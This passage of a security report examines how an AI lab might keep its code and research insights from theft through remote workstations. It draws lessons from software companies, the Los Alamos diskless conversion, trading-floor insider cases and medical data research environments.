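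The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that strong security measures were needed and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the cost in a particular organisation. Of the 20 participants, their report lists eight under security engineering or security leadership and only one under AI research. The group was therefore much better placed to judge what an attacker could do than how the measures would affect research.

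The disagreement depends on how much a measure slows research and how much it reduces the risk of theft. As a rough example, suppose a lab is six months ahead of a rival state, and a theft of its insights would erase the lead. A measure that slows research by 20 percent sets the lab back 2.4 months a year, so to break even it has to reduce the yearly chance of such a theft by 40 percentage points. If the slowdown is 5 percent, a reduction of 10 points is enough.

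This overstates the loss if research depends more on scarce computing power than on staff time, because the chips keep running at the same speed. It also covers only the lab's lead and leaves out any danger to the public if another state gets the technology. But it shows why people who agree about the threat can still reach opposite conclusions if one expects a 5 percent loss and the other expects 50 percent.

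### How resistance becomes a security problem

Researchers who work around a slow approved system are usually trying to meet a deadline, and rarely set out to defeat it. At the language-learning company Duolingo, the oldest and largest program had become so hard to build on a laptop that most developers gave up and sent their changes straight to the servers meant for final testing, according to the company's *Developer onboarding with GitHub Codespaces*. Remote workspaces, which took eight minutes to start, gave them a practical way to test their changes first. If security made remote workspaces just as hard to use, researchers would presumably work around them too.

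Private copies are the most direct threat to a remote design. At Discord, sending large web pages over the network slowed front-end (user-facing) work, and many engineers preferred to do it on their laptops while keeping back-end work on the remote machine. When a change affected both, they had to split the code between the two machines or synchronise it. The same could easily happen with plots and notebooks in an AI lab. A researcher who finds remote graphs too slow might download the results, then the plotting script, and soon have a small part of the repository on the laptop.

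Companies sometimes build their own ways to move files off remote machines. Uber planned to make each remote machine's drive appear automatically on the developer's laptop, because people needed to move files between the two. That is sensible for a company that wants faster builds, but it has much the same effect as drive redirection. A lab can instead offer a more limited way to transfer files, such as a folder that accepts only images of graphs and records every transfer.

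When people work on personal accounts and devices, as in the LastPass theft, the lab can't see that work at all. A researcher who can't use an AI assistant in the workspace could photograph an error message and ask an assistant about it through a personal account on their phone. Before the lab bans a popular tool, it should have a replacement that people are willing to use.

Shopify says that before Spin, some of its teams built and ran unofficial test versions of the company's main software in the cloud. In a lab, a server that the security team doesn't know about would have no egress control and probably no one to update it.

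Exceptions are harder to notice because somebody approved them. In July 2023 Google began a trial that cut some employees' desktop computers off from the general internet. They could still use internal tools and Google's own sites, including Gmail, so a malicious attachment could presumably still reach them. CircleID's *Google limits some employees access to the internet* (2023) reports that some also lost the right to install software or run administrative commands. CNBC's *Google restricting internet access to some employees to reduce cyberattack risk* reports that the company first selected more than 2,500 people. After feedback, it let them opt out and invited volunteers, and people whose jobs required the internet could get an exemption.

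Letting people opt out was reasonable for a trial, but it would be weak as a permanent arrangement because the people who opt out of a security measure may be those with the most varied work and the widest access. If a lab of 1,000 people exempts 2 percent, 20 laptops still hold code. If those laptops belong to senior researchers, an intelligence service could target only them and lose little.

A lab can limit this by having every exception expire after a few weeks unless a named manager renews it. It should also study the requests for exceptions. Shopify deliberately made it slightly awkward to add another service in its older development tool, so that developers would talk to their team first. When more and more developers asked for help at that point, the people who ran the tool realised it no longer met developers' needs. If 50 researchers ask to download results for plotting, the lab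 probably needs a faster plotting tool more than a stricter policy.

These examples show that capable, well-meaning engineers will work around the rules when the approved way is slow enough. They come from ordinary software companies, so they don't show how often researchers at a frontier lab would do the same. A lab that ignores this risk may pay for a remote system and still have the files it most wants to protect on laptops.

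### Coding agents that work on servers

Until recently, most people who objected to remote-only work assumed that a person types the code. At some companies, agents now write a good share of it, and they can run without a laptop. Shopify, which had moved its developers back to local machines, runs an agent called River in isolated environments on its servers. Staff start it with a Slack message. Shopify's *Under the River* reports that River helped write one in eight of the company's accepted code changes. In one 30-day period, it ran 59,918 sessions and contributed to 3,536 accepted changes, or about one for every 17 sessions, so people evidently also used it for many other tasks. The median session lasted 19 minutes.

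The file-storage company Dropbox built a similar system. *Introducing Nova, our internal platform for coding agents* (White and Altschuler, 2026) describes a service that gives each agent an isolated environment with a snapshot of the code. An engineer describes the task and can specify tests that the result must pass. If the tests fail, the system sends the results back to the agent so that it can try again. Dropbox uses the service, among other things, to repair tests that pass on some attempts and fail on others. It runs the test at least 100 times after each proposed repair and allows up to five rounds.

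Screen delay matters much less when an agent takes 19 minutes to answer. A researcher could also start several remote tasks before a flight and read the results after landing, whereas an agent running on the laptop would stop when the lid closed. In the example day, editing and small experiments take three and a half hours. If agents do much of that work, the researcher spends more of the time writing instructions and reading proposed changes, and a slightly slow screen affects those tasks less.

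White and Altschuler found that an agent running its own tests could spend hours waiting for them, so Dropbox has ordinary software run the tests and call the agent back if one fails. A lab could use the same approach for machine learning training runs that take hours. The agent would prepare the experiment and stop, and a scheduler would restart it when the results were ready. The researcher's laptop would need to show only the request, the changes and a few graphs.

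Agents also make some security rules more burdensome, because the more work agents do, the more a researcher loses if the rules forbid the best one. RAND's ISL4 ban on outside coding assistants would have been a minor inconvenience a few years ago. Today it could be one of the most disruptive rules in the framework, unless the lab puts enough computing power inside the protected network to run its own models.

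Shopify's way of working also conflicts with compartments. River accepts no private messages, and every conversation with it is open by default to other employees. Shopify considers this one of its main strengths, because people learn from each other's sessions and the company uses the records to improve the agent. In a frontier lab, the same archive would give anyone who broke into a single account a searchable record of how the lab solves its problems. The lab could keep a separate archive for each project and open it only to people already working there, but researchers would then be unable to learn from the sessions of another team that had already solved the same problem.

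## Classified networks, trading floors and medical data enclaves

Weapons scientists, traders and medical researchers have long done some of their most sensitive work remotely, on computers they can't physically access. The US government adopted this arrangement mainly to stop people from carrying secrets out on portable discs. Banks wanted to move hot, noisy computers out of crowded rooms, and holders of medical records wanted to let outsiders study the data without taking copies.

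### Missing discs at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy. *Information Security* (2009), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists security lapses at the laboratory. In 1999 a scientist copied classified files onto unmarked discs and took them away. In 2000 two hard drives with weapon design information went missing. They turned up weeks later behind a copying machine, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Letter from POGO to DOE Secretary Bodman regarding unnecessary ongoing cybersecurity weaknesses*.

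The same letter describes an August 2000 plan to stop using removable media at all the weapons laboratories in less than six months, for $10 million to $15 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories within the department, dropped the plan. Nextgov's *Taming the wild west* (2004) cites a 2000 memo in which Peter Stockton, then an adviser to the energy secretary, blamed the decision on officials' fear of hurting morale. Stockton later joined the Project On Government Oversight, so the two accounts may not be independent.

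The Department of Energy (2004) returned to the idea on 7 May 2004, when Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed moving classified work to diskless workstations within five years. Two months later, Los Alamos took an inventory and could not find two Zip discs, a portable storage format of the time. The department told every facility to stop work involving such media from 26 July while each checked what it had (*Energy Secretary Abraham Directs Complex-Wide Stand-Down of Classified Operations*, 2004).

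Investigators later concluded that the two discs had never existed, although staff had issued inventory labels for them. The scare still showed that the laboratory couldn't keep track of its media, which is unsurprising given that it had 87,000 pieces in 2003.

GAO found that by March 2008 Los Alamos had cut that number to about 4,300, mostly by moving the information onto its classified network. Expanding the network, which included installing diskless equipment, cost $48 million in 2009 dollars between fiscal years 2005 and 2008. That is about $12,600 for each of the network's 3,800 users, though part of it paid for general infrastructure. Los Alamos spent at least three times what the 2000 plan had allowed for all the laboratories combined, so that plan was probably far too optimistic.

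Outside experts doubted the five-year schedule. One analyst told Nextgov that ten years might be more realistic, and others expected scientists to resist. The department later set a deadline of 30 September 2008. *Diskless Conversion Project helping Lab manage information security risk* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, March 2008) reports that the work was on target, although the project had at first received no extra money and managers were still reviewing requests for exemptions. Sandia National Laboratories, another weapons laboratory, listed the "endgame" of its own conversion among its highlights for 2008. The magazine FCW (2009) praised the head of the department's programme for a thin client that had proved "impenetrable in testing".

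Martinez's *Medialess Computing* gives the clearest figures for a finished conversion. The weapons engineering staff at Los Alamos had 1,566 users of classified computers, all with diskless desktops. Their computers, including the hard drives, were kept in vaults, with only a keyboard, screen and mouse at each desk. Only the computers that controlled machinery still had a disk on site. These are the laboratories' own accounts, so they are better evidence that the equipment was in place than that it worked as intended.

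### A theft from inside the vault

The most instructive failure happened during the conversion. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory* describes how a subcontractor's employee scanned classified documents in a vault-type room, an alarmed room approved for storing classified material. On 17 October 2006, local police were called to the employee's home, where they found a flash drive of classified files and several hundred printed pages.

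The computers in that room stood in racks, and nobody had disabled their USB ports. The laboratory had bought racks with locks after an earlier incident, then decided that racks inside a vault didn't need locking. The employee also had access to a fast printer that the job didn't require. Colleagues said the room was so noisy that they wouldn't have heard it running.

Staff who configured diskless computers had discussed the open ports by email about six months earlier, but the laboratory never adopted a common solution. After the theft, the department put glue in USB ports as a stopgap, according to the Project On Government Oversight.

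Moving computers from offices to a vault had protected them from people in the offices, but not from the employee, who worked in the vault. An AI lab that centralises its code is similarly exposed to the people who run its servers. There may be few of them, but each can reach far more than a researcher with a laptop could.

### Choosing the terminals

Douglas's *Classified Medialess Computing in the Applied Physics Division* explains how a 400-person division at Los Alamos chose its equipment in 2008. The division already used diskless PCs but considered them too risky because a user could start one from a rescue disc, attach a drive, plug in a microphone or connect two networks that were supposed to stay apart. The team compared several replacements, including KVM extenders, which connect a screen, keyboard and mouse to a computer elsewhere in the building.

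| Option | Cost or main limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue KVM extender | About $10,000 a pair, three pairs of optical fibre for each desk, and a range of 1,000 metres | Secure, but the cabling would cost millions |
| Digital KVM extender | Screen resolution too low for scientific graphics, and still one computer per person | Rejected |
| Home-made Linux terminals | Cheap hardware, but a lot of development work | Possible fallback |
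| Sun Ray zero client | About $500 and 8 watts each | Chosen |

The division spent $2 million on the new system, or $5,000 a person. Most of that must have gone on servers, because the terminals cost so little. The maker, Sun Microsystems, recommended one processor core for every 20 users, but the division bought one for every two. It also added four servers just for 3D graphics, which the terminals handled badly. An AI lab may likewise have to spend far more than the standard amount if it wants researchers to accept remote desktops.

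Before the purchase, the laboratory's security testers attacked the system. They found a flaw in the server software, which Sun fixed within two weeks. They also found that an administrator could easily switch off the setting that limited the USB ports to keyboards and mice. The division therefore planned a firewall between the offices and the servers to enforce the limit even if an administrator switched the setting off.

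Douglas's team assumed that every office was hostile. The servers went into a vault, in locked racks that two people had to open together. The team also planned automatic alerts for people who printed too often or worked unusual hours. Douglas expected these measures to keep a thief at a desk from taking data faster than a video camera could record it, which is the same limit that applies to any display channel.

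People still needed discs to send data to outside partners or move it between networks of different classification. Los Alamos put about two-thirds of its remaining accountable media in one "super" vault, where security staff did the copying for everyone. An AI lab that must occasionally send files to a partner could also have security staff handle the transfers in one place, since monitoring one transfer point is easier than checking hundreds of exceptions.

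### From missing discs to network access

Laboratory officials acknowledged to GAO in 2008 that putting everything on the network traded a physical risk for a computer security risk. A senior official said the laboratory kept that risk low by controlling access to the network. A year later, GAO tested five of the network's most important systems and found that users had more access than their work required and that the laboratory didn't always manage passwords securely. The laboratory also couldn't trace some actions to the person responsible and had no inventory of the critical information on the network. The auditors thought a knowledgeable insider could exploit these weaknesses. The NNSA replied that the laboratory had already fixed many of them.

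The most useful warning for an AI lab is probably that moving every repository to its servers before deciding who needs which one could make insider theft easier. Someone who once had to steal a particular disc might now reach the same files, and many others, from an ordinary terminal.

The terminals were also a small part of what protected Los Alamos. GAO reported that the laboratory spent $140 million on security in fiscal year 2007 and employed more than 900 people to provide it. With 12,000 to 14,000 people on site each day, that was about one security worker for every 14 people and over $10,000 a person a year. The laboratory also guards plutonium, so an AI lab would need less. But the comparison suggests that a lab that spent $5,000 a person on terminals, and little on guards or monitoring, would be paying mainly for the cheapest part of the system.

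Los Alamos could also rely on safeguards that most AI labs can't. The government investigates everyone who handles its nuclear secrets, the classified network has no connection to the internet, and guards may search people on their way out. Nuclear weapon designs also stay sensitive for decades, so slowing down the work does relatively little harm, whereas a training method may be valuable for only a year or two.

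### Several classified networks on one desk

Intelligence analysts often need information from several networks that must be kept apart, and they used to have a separate computer for each. The US Defense Intelligence Agency replaced many of these computers with Sun Ray terminals, which let analysts view several classified and unclassified networks at one desk. eWeek's *Intelligence Agency Thinks Thin* reports that 10,000 people used the terminals and that the agency planned to add 8,000 more by late 2008.

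The terminals connected to servers running Trusted Solaris, an operating system that attached a classification label to every window and file. If an analyst tried to paste text from a secret window into an unclassified one, the system blocked it unless the analyst had special permission. The networks stayed separate, and only their screen images appeared together on the terminal.

The agency's experience suggests that thousands of researchers could work with separate desktops for email and code on one terminal. The server that combines the desktop images is the weak point. It connects to all the networks, so an attacker who takes it over may be able to cross between them. The labels also can't stop a person from reading something in one window and retyping it in another. The agency could accept that risk more easily than a lab could because it had vetted its analysts and they worked in guarded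 buildings.

### NSA rules for classified work on the move

The National Security Agency (NSA) does allow some classified work outside those buildings. Under its Commercial Solutions for Classified programme, agencies can use commercial laptops, phones and tablets instead of special government encryption equipment, provided they follow detailed published rules. The NSA's *Capability Packages* lists version 2.6.0 of the rules for mobile devices as approved.

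Their central requirement is to encrypt the connection twice, with one tunnel inside another. The two tunnels must come from independent products and end at separate gateways. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the outer gateway reaches only a small intermediate network, where the data is still encrypted. The user must also keep control of the device, and the agency must register its design with the NSA.

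This is the most practical idea in the government's system for a lab, because the lab can buy all of the products. It would have helped against the NetScaler attacks of September 2026, when a single flaw was enough to take over the gateway. It has the same drawbacks and limits as putting the gateway behind a separate VPN.

The NSA's rules can allow a government employee to open classified material in a place that RAND's ISL4 would rule out for an AI researcher. This is partly because the government has already vetted the employee and can prosecute careless handling of secrets. A lab that copied the two encrypted tunnels without vetting its staff would lack the government's assurance about the person using them.

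### Why banks emptied the desks

A trader may watch six screens connected to two or three computers. If 300 traders sit in one room with two 200-watt computers each, the machines give off 120 kilowatts of heat, which the air conditioning has to remove. Replacing them with zero clients like those at Los Alamos would cut that to 2.4 kilowatts. It would also remove the fan noise from a room where people shout across desks and talk on the phone all day.

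Many banks and funds therefore moved the computers to a machine room and connected the desks to them with KVM extenders or zero clients. If a computer fails while the market is open, a technician can switch the trader to a spare within minutes. Removing drives and USB ports from the desk also makes files harder to copy, but banks would have had good reason to move the computers even without this benefit.

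Traders accept the arrangement partly because it hardly slows them down. The machine room is usually in the same building or a nearby one, so the network adds almost no delay, and each trader often has a dedicated computer. An AI lab can reproduce this in its main office, but not for a researcher on another continent.

Most trading floors also have supervisors within earshot and cameras overhead, and banks record many traders' calls and messages because regulators require it. Staff still sent business messages through WhatsApp and similar apps, and since late 2021 US regulators have fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion for failing to keep records of them. RAND's ISL4 ban on sharing insights over mobile messaging would have to overcome the same habit, without a regulator to enforce it.

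### How insiders took trading code

The most valuable secrets of trading firms, like those of AI labs, are compact pieces of code and the ideas behind them, and the people who write the code have to see it. Court records describe several ways some of them took the code.

On his last day as a programmer at the bank Goldman Sachs, in June 2009, Sergey Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of its trading code and uploaded them to a server in Germany, according to the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012). He then deleted the encryption program and the record of his commands. The FBI arrested him four weeks later, but he had already carried some of the code to a meeting at his new employer. Google took much longer to discover Linwei Ding's uploads.

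Samarth Agrawal, who worked for Société Générale in New York, printed the bank's trading code on thousands of sheets of paper and took them home, according to the same court's opinion in *United States v. Agrawal* (2013). The court had overturned Aleynikov's conviction partly because the code he uploaded was not a physical object, but it upheld Agrawal's because he took the code on paper. Congress has since changed the trade-secret law to cover cases like Aleynikov's.

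At the investment firm Citadel, Yihao Pu bypassed the restrictions on his work computer by running a virtual machine, which let him copy files to his own storage devices. He used the files to trade at home and lost about $40,000, according to *United States v. Pu* (2016). A state that stole a lab's training methods would probably have more success using them, because it could also supply the engineers and chips.

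| Case | Route out | Would a zero client have stopped it? | What else might have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleynikov | Upload to a foreign server | No, because he could have uploaded from the remote machine | A short list of permitted internet addresses |
| Agrawal | Paper | No, if he could still print | Printing only at a staffed counter |
| Pu | Personal storage devices | Probably, if it accepted only a keyboard and mouse | No right to install software on his work computer |

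All three cases ended in court, so they may reflect which thieves firms catch more than which methods are most common. They also involved people who wrote or worked with code, who usually need more freedom on their computers than ordinary traders do. An AI researcher's needs are much closer to Aleynikov's than to a trader's, so the design may be harder to apply to researchers than to traders.

### Medical data in research environments

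Hospitals and statistics offices, by contrast, want outside researchers to use their data. A researcher may need the records of a million patients to find out whether a drug causes strokes. Removing the names doesn't make these records safe to hand out, because a birth month, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify someone. Many countries therefore keep the records in a secure research environment, where approved researchers work by remote desktop and can take away only results that somebody has checked.

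*Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas et al., 2019) describes a five-tier design from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI. Tier 0 is for open data, and tier 4 is for data whose release could threaten people's safety. From tier 2 upwards, researchers work in a remote desktop with no internet access and can't copy text out of it. At tier 3 they also need a managed device in a controlled room, and can install only packages from an approved list.

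The tiers exist partly to avoid unnecessary security. If every project had to follow the strictest rules, researchers with harmless data would lose time needlessly and look for ways around the system. The lead researcher and the data providers therefore decide together which tier a project needs, and an independent referee joins them for the more sensitive ones. An AI lab could classify its repositories in the same way. It would probably need a referee too, since a team may be tempted to rate its own work as harmless to keep its tools.

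Researchers using OpenSAFELY, a related British system, write their analysis using made-up data, then submit the code to run on real patient records that they can't browse. Its first large study, in 2020, covered more than 17 million people. The system is close to RAND's idea of letting staff use model weights only through reviewed functions, and it shows that demanding research is possible without direct access to the data. The same approach wouldn't protect a lab's training code, because the code itself is what the lab needs to keep secret.

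### Checking what leaves

When a researcher in one of these environments wants to take out a table or graph, they put it in an outgoing folder. A trained reviewer, often two, then checks that it doesn't reveal anything about an individual. A common rule is to remove any figure based on fewer than ten people. The reviewer may also have to compare requests. If one table counts 240 patients in a town and another counts 239 after leaving out people over 100, anyone with both tables can work out that exactly one patient is over 100.

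Suppose 1,000 AI researchers each wanted to export two files a day, and two reviewers each spent five minutes on every file. The lab would need about 42 full-time reviewers. It can avoid most of this work by letting colleagues read results inside the protected network, so that only files going to partners or the public need review.

The reviewers' rules are harder for a lab to copy. They depend on counting the patients behind a figure, and there is no similar way to measure how much a graph reveals about a training method. A reviewer at a lab would need to understand the research well enough to recognise an important idea, and would therefore learn the lab's best ideas from many projects. That would make reviewers attractive recruits for an intelligence service.

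### UK Biobank's move to a remote platform

UK Biobank holds genetic and health data on half a million British volunteers. For years, approved researchers around the world downloaded the data to their own computers. Biobank opened a remote platform in 2021 and began making it the standard way to use the data in 2024.

Many researchers disliked the change. Their universities already had computing clusters, but the researchers now had to pay for time on a commercial cloud. They also had to rewrite programs that worked well on their own machines, and found it harder to combine Biobank's data with data from other studies. An AI lab would avoid the first objection, because it pays for the computers in any case, but its own researchers might have complaints similar to the other two.

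The move also had no effect on the copies that researchers already had. In March 2026 the Guardian reported that Biobank data had appeared online dozens of times, often because researchers had accidentally published it with their code. An AI lab that changed its policy would have the same problem with its laptops, and would have to find and wipe old copies of its repositories, including those in backups and on the machines of people who have left.

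A more serious leak followed in April 2026, when the British technology minister Ian Murray told Parliament that sellers in China had advertised Biobank data on Alibaba's shopping sites. The data didn't include names or addresses. Biobank withdrew access from three research institutions and suspended its platform while it added limits on file exports. That response implies that large exports had been possible until then, and that Biobank had relied mostly on its contracts with researchers to prevent them.

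Biobank had moved the work to remote machines without strictly checking what left them, although the Turing Institute's design had treated such a check as essential seven years earlier. The contracts gave Biobank grounds to punish the institutions, but couldn't bring the data back. A contract is likely to help a lab even less against a foreign state, because the thief may be beyond the reach of courts in the lab's country.

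### Controls around the terminal

| Control | Nuclear weapons laboratory | Trading floor | Medical research environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People with a government clearance and a need for the information | Employees, after background checks | Trained researchers with an approved project |
| The room | Guarded site, vaults and searches at the exit | Badge-controlled floor with cameras and supervisors | Often the researcher's own office, or a controlled room for sensitive data |
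| The network | Separate from the internet | Private link to the machine room, though programmers often have internet access | Remote desktop that can't reach the internet |
| Taking files out | A staffed vault for the few who need discs | Blocked ports and monitored uploads | A person reviews each result, where the rules are strict |
| Watching users | Alerts for unusual printing or hours, as planned at Los Alamos | Recorded calls and messages | Logs of who ran which analysis |
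| Known way through | Open USB ports and a printer inside a vault | Uploads, paper and a virtual machine | Large exports that only a contract forbade |
| Hardest part for an AI lab to copy | Clearances, guards and legal powers | Having everyone close to the machine room | Clear rules for what is safe to release |
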